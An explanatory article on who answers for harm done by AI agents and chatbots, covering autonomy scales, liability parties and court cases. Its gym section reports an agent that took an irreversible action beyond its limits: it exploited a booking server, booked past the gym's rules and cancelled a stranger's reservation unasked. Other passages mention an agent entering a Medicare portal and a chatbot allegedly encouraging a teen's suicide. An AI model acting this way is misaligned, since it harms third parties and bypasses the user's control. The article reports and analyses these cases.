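# AI agents and chatbots: how autonomy complicates attributing harmful actions

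## What an AI agent is and who takes part in what it does

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes several steps towards a goal and acts in outside systems as it goes. It may book a table, pay an invoice, delete a file or publish a web page. A chatbot is a conversational system that produces text or media for a person to read and possibly act on. Most current agents and chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast quantities of existing text, and the same model can be used in either. The difference is that an agent's output can go straight to a bank or a company's database, so money may move before anyone looks, while a chatbot's answer stays on a screen until someone acts on it.

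This makes it harder to determine who should answer for a harm. If a chatbot recommends a foolish payment and a reader makes it, the chatbot's maker may deserve some blame, but the reader saw the advice and could have ignored it. If an agent makes the same payment, the person who started it may have typed one sentence an hour earlier and not foreseen the payment. Several companies helped determine what the agent could do, and each knows only part of what happened.

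Software agents are older than language models. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of automatic stock management and ordering. Such programs did one job within limits someone had set in advance. Language models let people hand over a wider range of jobs, because an instruction can now be an ordinary sentence that doesn't spell out the steps.

### One refund, step by step

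In a hypothetical example, a customer writes to an online shop to ask for a refund because her kettle arrived cracked. A clerk forwards the message to an agent with the words "please deal with this". The agent can call four pieces of software, known as tools, to search the order records, fetch the refund policy, issue refunds and send email.

1. The goal. Software around the model collects the clerk's instruction, the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and a description of the four tools, and passes all of it to the model as text.
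2. The plan. The model produces a list of steps: find the order, check it against the policy, refund or refuse, write to the customer. A clerk with a chatbot could get the same list, and would then decide whether to follow it.
3. The tool call. The model's next output names the order-search tool and supplies the customer's surname as the thing to look for. The model itself searches nothing. Ordinary software reads the request and runs it.
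4. The result. The search returns two orders under that surname. The software adds them to the text so far and passes the whole lot back to the model. With a chatbot, the clerk would have run the search, and would now decide which order is the right one.
5. The next step. The model selects an order and calls the policy tool, which returns a rule that items under £50 need no photograph. The model then calls the refund tool with an order number and the sum of £34. With a chatbot, the clerk would decide here whether the rule covers a cracked kettle, and then whether to issue the refund.
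6. The end. The model writes an email and calls the tool that sends it. With a chatbot, the clerk would read the draft and decide whether to send it. The loop stops when the model's output contains no further tool call.

The clerk with the chatbot makes five decisions about this kettle, while the clerk with the agent makes only the decision to hand the matter over. Weeks earlier, people at the shop decided which tools the agent gets for refunds in general, whether the amount is capped, and whether anybody has to confirm. General decisions like these are harder to connect with one bad outcome than a click on a particular refund would be.

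The step most likely to cause trouble here is choosing between two orders. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, that scores tool calls part by part, and its parts serve as a list of what can go wrong. An agent may call a tool when none is needed, fail to call one when it should, pick the wrong tool, or pick the right tool but fill in the wrong details, as when it refunds the right sum on somebody else's order.

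### What the definitions have in common

Lassiter and Bent point out that there was still no standard definition of an AI agent in September 2026. They compare OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes the outcome ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic's, which emphasizes the mechanism (the model directs its own process and use of tools). This vagueness affects users. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

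Public bodies agree more closely. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community in May, and the resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), identifies three features that matter for liability. Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. Planning means breaking a goal into sub-tasks, choosing among courses of action and adapting when one fails. Action through tools means changing something in the digital or physical world. This last feature separates agents from generative AI, which tends only to produce outputs for a human to act on.

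The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives much the same picture. It describes agents that pursue goals, which users often state in plain language, and that have tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. It calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The third account is *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper in which staff at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared existing definitions. According to PPC Land's trade-press article *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and nearly as many mention autonomy. Many but not all mention influence on the environment, which is a little surprising because that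 feature matters most to anyone investigating a harm.

The OECD also distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that the industry uses interchangeably. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of the working paper, describes an AI agent as a single system that perceives and acts with a degree of autonomy. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide a task among themselves and work on it for longer with little supervision. The refund agent is a single system. If it handed the policy question to another agent and the email to a third, an investigator would have to go through the outputs of all three.

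Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and objects that they don't separate what a model can do from how somebody has built a system around it, and that they treat autonomy as a single quantity. The first objection matters for attribution. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and links to other applications. If the same model is moved from a chat window to the shop's refund tools, the damage it can do changes greatly even though nobody has retrained it. "Did the model do it?" is therefore a poor first question, because the model produced text and somebody else arranged for that text to issue refunds.

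### Earlier accounts, and a difference of degree

Researchers anticipated the problem before such systems were in wide use. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (February 2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. They named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if it had a particular measurable objective, and long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions build on one another over time. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes. A more agentic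 system does all of this once given a topic, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include.

Chan and colleagues also answered the objection, still raised today, that attributing agency to a machine excuses its makers. They replied that agency and responsibility are separate. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though it was the employee who acted. Attributing agency to a system in their sense "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans". They also warned that people who think a machine can never have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own.

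Later in 2023, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, also treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It listed four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the ability to adapt to the unexpected, and independent execution, meaning how far the system can reliably reach its goal with little human supervision. The two lists overlap but are not the same. Shavit and colleagues were partly measuring competence, so a very competent system that only answers questions would score well on the complexity of its goals, even though any action would be left to the person reading its answers.

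The refusal to draw a sharp line still makes sense. Consumer chatbots now have tools, so a single conversation can begin with advice and end with a change to somebody's calendar. Some agents, meanwhile, ask for approval before every step, so their users read and decide nearly as often as the clerk with the chatbot did. It is therefore more sensible to classify each act than the whole product, according to whether a person saw that step before it took effect and could have stopped it. The product's name doesn't settle this, and the answer can change within a single session.

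### Levels of autonomy

Several scales rate how much an agent does on its own. The most useful for attribution is the five-level scale in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), because it focuses on the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts this scale and places it in a line that runs from a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work to the car industry's levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues apply the same request, "Help me understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States", at all five levels, keeping the model and tools the same.

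| Level | User's role | What happens to the research request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and opens the sources. The agent suggests search terms and summarises on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They split the tasks, and the user can take over any of them. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice on direction and sources. The user can comment or pause it, but cannot take control. |
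| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that requires a sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

("Operator" has a broader sense in questions of attribution, where it means whoever runs a particular agent, whether an organisation or an individual and at any of the five levels.)

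The model and tools are the same in every row of the table, so the level of autonomy cannot be a by-product of the agent's capability. Feng and colleagues call it a design decision. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple job. Treating autonomy as a design decision helps an inquiry into harm because someone made that decision, and investigators can ask who set the agent to run that way.

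The scale doesn't measure how much an agent's tools let it do. Feng and colleagues treat that separately, as agency. In their example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Two agents at level 4 may differ greatly in the harm they can do if one can read a calendar and the other can empty a bank account. Jego's objection to treating autonomy as a single quantity applies here too, at least when someone uses the level alone to measure risk.

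At level 4, a person signs off on the consequential actions, but this safeguard depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential and the person understanding what the request for approval means. Shavit and colleagues warned that users who must approve many actions will approve each one quickly, and that the procedure can become a formality. Feng and colleagues add that if a level 4 agent needs only one easy approval to reach a result that a level 5 agent reaches alone, the risks of the two are similar. A log entry that reads "approved by user" is therefore evidence that somebody clicked, but not of how much that person understood.

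### Why long tasks go wrong more often

Autonomy also changes the odds. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that each step has a 1% chance of error, and that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one of them makes an error at any other neither more nor less likely. Each step goes right with probability 0.99. All 100 go right with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.366. The chance of at least one error is therefore

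1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634,

or roughly 63%. With an error rate of one in a thousand the figure falls to about 9.5%. To keep the whole task at a 1% risk, each step could go wrong only about once in ten thousand times.

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is almost certainly false for real agents. An agent that has picked the wrong order carries the mistake into the refund and the email. Errors therefore cluster, so fewer tasks contain an error, but those that do tend to contain several. If a task has 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each, the average is one error per task whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance that a task contains any error could be anywhere from 1%, if errors occur at every step or none, to 100%, if no two errors ever occur in the same task.

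An error also doesn't always lead to harm. An agent may receive an error message and try again, and a check that catches nine errors in ten lowers the 63% to the same 9.5%. The clerk who reads each chatbot answer before acting on it is an imperfect check of this kind. Without the clerk, simple mistakes can compound over many steps, as Feng and colleagues observe of their level 5. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that agents fail more often on longer tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since they wrote, but people are tempted to hand over longer tasks as error rates fall, and the extra steps raise the chance of an error again.

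If one of an agent's 100 steps went wrong and all were equally error-prone, an investigator has no more reason to suspect step 3 than step 97. The damage may also appear long after the error. This is why there is interest in provenance records, logs that link each step an agent takes to the instruction, model, tool and party behind it.

### The parties behind an agent

IMDA sorts the parties who may be liable or suffer a loss into seven groups. The table follows IMDA's working list of what each group does and doesn't control, using the shop's agent as an example.

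| Party | In the refund case | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Training data, model design, safety tests, built-in limits on output | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
| Tool provider | The firm behind the payment tool | The tool's code, security and access rules | When an agent calls the tool, and why |
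| Platform provider | The service on which somebody assembled the agent | Terms of use, the models and applications on offer, the platform's security | The form the agent finally takes |
| System provider | The firm that built the refund agent and sells it to shops | Standing instructions, choice of tools, order of tasks, approval features | How far a shop relies on the agent, and the quality of the shop's data |
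| Deployer | The shop | The agent's permissions, the jobs it gets, the rules for human oversight | Flaws in the system's design, failures of other firms' tools |
| End user | The clerk | The instruction, the monitoring, any approvals | Design flaws and outages |
| Third party | A customer | Very little, beyond contesting a decision or seeking a remedy | Everything that the other parties decided |

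The parties in this chain with more control over the model know less about how the agent is being used. The model developer has the most influence over the agent's basic behaviour but knows the least about individual tasks, such as handling a complaint about a kettle. The clerk knows the details of the complaint but cannot change the model. Between them, the system provider and the shop add memory, tools and access to records, a combination the model developer will never have tested. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how much model developers should therefore be expected to do. Some would expect them to deal only with general risks, such as invented facts or data leaks, and leave the rest to parties closer to where the agent is used. Others replied that the party with the most control over the model should do more during development and share more information with everyone else.

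IMDA offers these groups as archetypes and does not claim that they are strictly separate. A company that trains a model and also sells the finished agent belongs to several groups at once, and so sees more than a company in only one. Shavit and colleagues use only three main parties (model developer, system deployer and user). Their "system deployer" both builds and operates the system, a role that IMDA divides. The EU's AI Act has its own categories, "providers" and "deployers". IMDA's longer working list adds those who supply and run the software that co-ordinates multi-step work. An agent may also take instructions from another agent. Feng and colleagues imagine a chatbot that passes a health question to a specialised medical agent and so becomes its user.

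With so many parties involved, it is easy to shift blame. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who lives far from Japan and asks an assistant to buy what is needed for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the system deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept the agent from spending money. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each party has some grounds for blaming the others, and in the worst case the party that bears the loss could not reasonably have prevented it.

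### Three questions about a harmful act

Suppose that in the kettle example the refund goes through correctly, but the email to the customer contains the home address of the other woman with the same surname. That woman is a third party, and her complaint raises three questions that people often treat as one.

Identification means finding out which operator ran the agent. Here it is easy, because the email came from the shop. It would be much harder if an agent had published the address from an anonymous account, because the victim might not even know an agent was involved. Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each running agent an identifier that can be traced to its user, at least where money or private data are at stake, while allowing anonymity elsewhere.

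Causal attribution means identifying which choices, components and events produced the harm, and knowing that the agent belonged to the shop leaves this wide open. The search tool returned both women's records, and the model copied from the wrong one. The system provider let emails go out without a check, the shop gave the agent access to every customer's address, and the clerk wrote only "please deal with this". If any one of these had been different, the email might have been harmless. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, calls this situation "many hands". A good provenance record would show the order of events, though perhaps not why the model took the wrong address. Models can explain their steps as they go, but IMDA cautions that such an explanation is itself generated text and may not match the process that led to the output.

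Even a complete account of what caused the harm would not settle who is responsible for it, morally or legally. IMDA's group distinguished a practical problem, that the full facts may be too costly or too secret to obtain, from a problem of principle, that even the full facts may not show who is to blame or in what shares. Tracing one misdirected address to five contributions, for example, does not establish how to divide the blame. Assigning responsibility also requires a standard, such as what care the shop owed its customers or what a system provider should have tested.

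It is also possible to answer one of these questions without answering the others. A website's records may show each request an agent made without showing whose agent it was. A legal system can determine who pays without finding out which component failed. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, is attractive to victims for this reason.

If autonomy is a design decision, an agent's level of autonomy is not enough to determine who is liable for harm, because someone other than the developer may have chosen that level. Interface proposes something close to a standard based on autonomy, in which the user carries most of the liability for agents under close supervision and developers carry more as the user's control shrinks. The principle behind it, that people should not answer for what they could not control, is sound enough. But suppose the system provider shipped the refund agent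 with an approval step before every email, and the shop switched it off to save the clerk's time. The agent now runs at a higher level of autonomy and the clerk controls less, so a rule based only on the level would move liability towards the developer and away from the shop that removed the check.

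## A chatbot's false statements: Air Canada and Google's AI summaries

Two rulings about false statements show how attribution works when a system only produces text. In each case, a single company ran the system, someone had kept a copy of the text, and the judges didn't need to find out why the software went wrong.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the chatbot's answer from Moffatt's screenshot. According to the answer, customers who had to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within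 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The answer also linked to another page of the website, where the policy did not allow customers to claim the discount after travelling.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link, and the airline did not refund the difference.

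The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as a negligent misrepresentation claim. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's interpretation of a much vaguer argument, but people often quote it as the airline's own. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) does so. Rivers rejected the argument,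 and California has since rejected by statute the defense that an autonomous AI is to blame. The chatbot was interactive but still part of the airline's website, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada either. Rivers found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one against the other.

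Moffatt's loss was the difference between the price of the two tickets and what they would have cost at the $380 fare, with taxes and charges added. Rivers put this at $650.88 and, with interest and tribunal fees, ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. (The figures in the decision actually come to $670.88. Rivers made two slips of $10 in adding them up, both in the airline's favour.)

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't establish whether a language model composed the answer or an employee had typed it in months before, or whether an outside firm had built the software. Moffatt didn't need to know any of this to hold Air Canada responsible. If a supplier was to blame, Air Canada could take that up with the supplier.

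### Google's summary of a publisher

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a generative AI system writes in reply to a search. Like a chatbot's answers, they are text for a person to read, though they are not conversations. On 28 May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction (a provisional order to stop doing something) against Google over two overviews about a German publishing house and one of its subsidiaries.

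The searches, on 20 and 26 January, combined the name of the publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Both overviews began with "Yes". Together they described a business that lured customers into subscription traps, changed its name often to avoid being traced, and sent bills based on phone calls that had never happened. They then advised readers on what to do about it. The overviews linked the publisher to some companies with which it had no connection. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publisher.

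The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

Google's main defence was that it runs a search engine, which automatically displays what other people have published. Under German law, a court can order whoever directly causes an interference to stop it, without proof of fault. Search engines have had a lighter duty since a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and must act only once they have notice of an obvious violation. The case therefore depended on whether the overview was Google's own statement or a display of other people's.

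LG München I held that the statement was Google's because the overviews had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also have checked the overviews against the linked pages without contacting anyone. The court added that any other ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites for a statement that none of them had made.

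Google also argued that sensible users see the links, know not to trust AI blindly, and can check for themselves. The court accepted that users might be able to check. But a false statement does not become lawful because further research would disprove it, and German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that make a complete claim on their own. The overviews also made complete claims on their own, and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

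The court gave free speech little weight. It classed some of the statements as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but reasoned that an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction and is mainly part of Google's business.

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The publisher lost on two points. It had not shown that it did not work with a particular debt collector, and another statement it objected to appeared in neither overview.

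The order is provisional. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and that it said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". No appeal decision had been reported by early December 2026.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's control. A perfume maker had objected to AI summaries that compared its scents with cheap imitations. Beckmann (2026) reports in *LG Berlin II* that the court found Google did not steer the content of the summaries and merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's material. The two decisions can both stand, because the Berlin case was a trademark case about whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. Still, the courts described the same kind of system in nearly opposite terms. Google controls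 how the system works in general but does not choose the individual sentences. A court can emphasize either fact, and the same will be true for anyone who supplies an agent.

### Why attribution was manageable

In both cases the text appeared on the company's own website, so its source was easy to identify. The evidence was also simple. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the publisher had emails with the overviews attached. Without those copies the publisher might have had no case, because Google's system later produced different text for the same search, including a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context.

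In both cases the false statement was easy to connect to the harm, though for different reasons. Moffatt made a decision after reading the chatbot's answer, but such a decision is a normal part of a misrepresentation claim, and the only question is whether the reliance was reasonable. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. In Munich the false statement was itself the injury. The publisher didn't ask for damages, so it did not have to find a customer who had read the overview and gone elsewhere.

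### When the user's own decision is the dispute

In the suits over chatbots and self-harm, the company is also known and the conversation is often saved. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their sixteen-year-old son Adam, who died in April 2025, and dissuaded him from telling his parents. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said he had misused the product.

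A transcript can establish what a chatbot produced, but not what would have happened if it had produced something else. That was easy to determine in Moffatt's case because it concerned the purchase of a ticket. A suicide may have many causes, and a defendant can argue that the person's own act, or an earlier illness, breaks the chain of causation between the text and the death. Under strict liability, the Raines would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that a defect in the product contributed to Adam's death.

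The Raines therefore focus their complaint on the company's choices as well as on the conversations. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If a jury accepts that such a safeguard would probably have worked, Adam's own decisions become less of an obstacle to their case, because the safeguard's purpose would have been to prevent those decisions.

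OpenAI has made a related argument in a case where the intervening act was a crime. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The dispute is about duty and foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of that type.

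The Raine case has not yet reached a verdict. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta. A Florida mother brought Garcia v. Character Technologies in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son died. A judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so that case will not resolve the question of causation either.

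### What changes with an agent

If Moffatt had asked a personal agent to book the flights at the bereavement rate, and the agent had misread the policy and bought full-fare tickets, the purchase itself would be the loss. Nobody would need to ask whether Moffatt had reasonably believed anything. An agent can therefore make causation easier to prove than a chatbot does, because there may be no intervening human decision of the kind that dominates the self-harm suits.

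It would be harder to prove what went wrong. Air Canada would see an ordinary purchase from a customer's account, and its website would have been accurate. Moffatt would have a receipt but no misleading statement to save, and the evidence of the error would be in logs held by the agent's supplier and perhaps a model developer. If the agent had instead harmed a stranger, that person might have no evidence at all and might not know whose agent it was. That problem was unlikely to arise with Air Canada's chatbot, which operated only on the airline's own website.

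The Munich court's reasoning about control would also be harder to apply to the booking agent. The court could hold Google responsible partly because only Google had influence over the system. For the agent, one company trained the model, another chose the tools, and Moffatt gave the instruction.

Several supposedly new issues with agents had already arisen with chatbots and AI summaries. Google's overviews varied from one search to the next and contained claims that no human had written. They also harmed a third party, a publisher that had not asked Google for a summary of itself. Defendants have already argued that users could have checked the information, and with agents they will presumably argue that the user approved the action.

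Schneier proposes extending the principle of these rulings to AI agents by treating each one as the agent of whoever deploys it. That works well for an airline that puts one on its website. But Schneier asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility when one of them buys something its user does not want. If the user counts as the person who deployed the agent, the user would have to pay under this rule.

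## An assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking

On 10 August 2026 ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that an AI agent working for a member of a Melbourne gym had broken the rules of the gym's booking system. It booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and later removed another member from a waitlist. Unlike Moffatt and the German publisher, the removed member had no saved text to complain about, and may still not know that an agent was responsible.

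Andrew Bird, a software developer at an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses, was the agent's end user. He ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He also did part of a system provider's job, because he set the agent up himself and decided what it could access.

In his post *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird called the project "a practical little automation" for classes that fill up fast. He wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it did. ABC later reported the cancellation, quoting the agent's messages about it. Bird has since taken the post down and told the BBC he was unavailable for an interview, so outsiders have little evidence to check the story against.

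### From a booking to a cancellation

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the incident to 30 April 2026. By then, users had been warned about both the model and the agent software. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and warned in its safety documentation that the model could become "overly agentic" when coding or using a computer, taking risky actions without first asking permission, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). A week after the release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw's developers could work on individual security holes but could not easily solve the underlying problem that the agent could act on its own. Durnas, in *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, advised people not to use OpenClaw at all because it was "only useful when it's dangerous".

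Bird first made an ordinary request, for a place in a gym class, and gave the agent permission to act for him in the booking system. The agent found that it could book much earlier than the gym's rules allowed. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* says several weeks earlier, while Bird's post says months. The website applied the gym's limit, but the server behind it, which receives requests and changes the records, accepted earlier bookings. Members using the website would probably never discover this, but an agent that sends requests straight to the server can.

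Then Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for another class, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had already tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Bird was now third. The supplier of the booking software had left out a check that would have stopped anyone from cancelling another person's reservation. Bird's own setup also did not require the agent to get his approval before changing someone else's booking.

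Bird asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, and it said it could not put the person back. The flaw apparently let one member cancel another's booking but not make one for them. Gym staff could presumably have restored the booking if someone had told them whose it was.

Finally, the agent drafted an email to the supplier's support staff that explained the flaw and suggested fixes. Bird notes that he had to tell it to write this, although it had cancelled a stranger's reservation without instruction.

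### A question or a request

Reports differ about Bird's crucial message. According to eSecurity Planet, he asked whether the agent could move him up, and according to ABC, he asked whether the move was possible. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, which sounds like an instruction.

Taking such a question as a request isn't absurd, since people ask "Can you pass the salt?" when they want the salt. But Bird's message didn't specify how the agent should do what he wanted. It could have watched for people dropping out, or written to the gym. A receptionist who heard the same words from a member would not think of crossing the first name off the list.

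The agent's reply suggests that it may instead have taken the message as a question and tried a cancellation to answer it, since that is the surest way to find out whether the server will accept one. But the test was itself the harmful act, and it was irreversible. The agent could have stopped after noticing that the check seemed to be missing, told Bird that moving up would probably work but would take away somebody else's place, and let him decide.

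If a chatbot had misunderstood Bird's question, Bird would only have had a bad plan to read. An approval step would have made the agent's misunderstanding nearly as harmless, because "Cancel this member's reservation?" is much clearer than the question Bird asked.

PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) covers the case, but its headline doesn't fit, because Bird supplied the goal, the access and the message that came just before the cancellation. He did not, however, make the decision to cancel. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary, describes the agent as acting autonomously but then classes the event as one in which the system was "used and misused", without making clear who misused it.

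### Could it happen again?

Because so much depends on one man's account, a re-creation by the security firm Aikido is useful. TechRepublic reports that Aikido built an imitation gym with two flaws like those in the press reports and connected it to an April build of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6. Aikido then held ten conversations with the agent, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. The agent got round the booking limit in nine of them, and in five of those after the user's first message. In two conversations, it cancelled a fictional member's reservation. Aikido said its researchers never explicitly told the agent to exploit a flaw.

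This makes Bird's story believable, though it can't confirm it. It also suggests that passing the booking limit was close to normal behaviour for this combination of model, agent software and flawed server, while cancelling a stranger's place was less common. Ten runs are too few to show how much less common, since two cancellations in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido had also left the model's extended reasoning off, and thought that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals. The figures apply only to this setup.

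The cancellation required both an agent that would try it and a server that would allow it. TechRepublic points out that the server's weaknesses are conventional, whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, put missing checks of this type first in its 2023 list of risks for such systems. The booking software's supplier therefore had the most specific warning, and its fix would have protected members from every agent and every dishonest person. Yet the AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, as alleged developers and Bird as the alleged deployer, while the booking software appears only among the systems implicated. An inquiry limited to who built and used the AI would miss the company that could most easily have prevented the harm.

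### Criminal intent

If Bird had cancelled the reservation himself, knowing he had no right to, he might have committed a crime. The obvious federal offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. The person must have caused the access or modification, intended to cause it, and known it was unauthorised.

Such a person is hard to find here. According to ABC, Bird learned of the cancellation only afterwards and tried to have it reversed, which is poor evidence that Bird intended it. Anthropic and the OpenClaw project presumably knew nothing about the gym. The only "knowledge" at the time of the cancellation was in the agent's output, which correctly described the missing check, but an agent is not a person a court can convict.

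Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, explained the problem in September, when Australians were discussing a later incident in which an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes him as calling AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor must prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. (He did not say whether anyone had committed an offence in that case.)

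This difficulty would not have arisen if the agent had reported the missing check and waited, and Bird had typed "go ahead". He would then have known what the agent was about to do and intended it, and the agent would have mattered no more to the prosecution than a keyboard does. That would have been a plausible offence, but there is none if the agent reported only after acting.

That gives a user who wants the result without the blame a reason to ask suggestive questions instead of giving orders. Courts can infer intention from circumstances, so such a user would not necessarily escape blame, and the conversation history would be important evidence. If Bird knew by then that his agent had got past the booking limit, he had some reason to think it might get past another. But booking too early takes nothing from a particular person, so the early bookings are weak evidence that he wanted a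 stranger removed. A prosecutor would more naturally focus on the early bookings themselves, at least if Bird knew about them and asked for more.

A defendant might also dispute whether the data was "restricted". The offence covers only data behind an access control system, and the booking system let any member cancel any reservation. A prosecutor could answer that members still had to log in, and that weak controls do not amount to permission.

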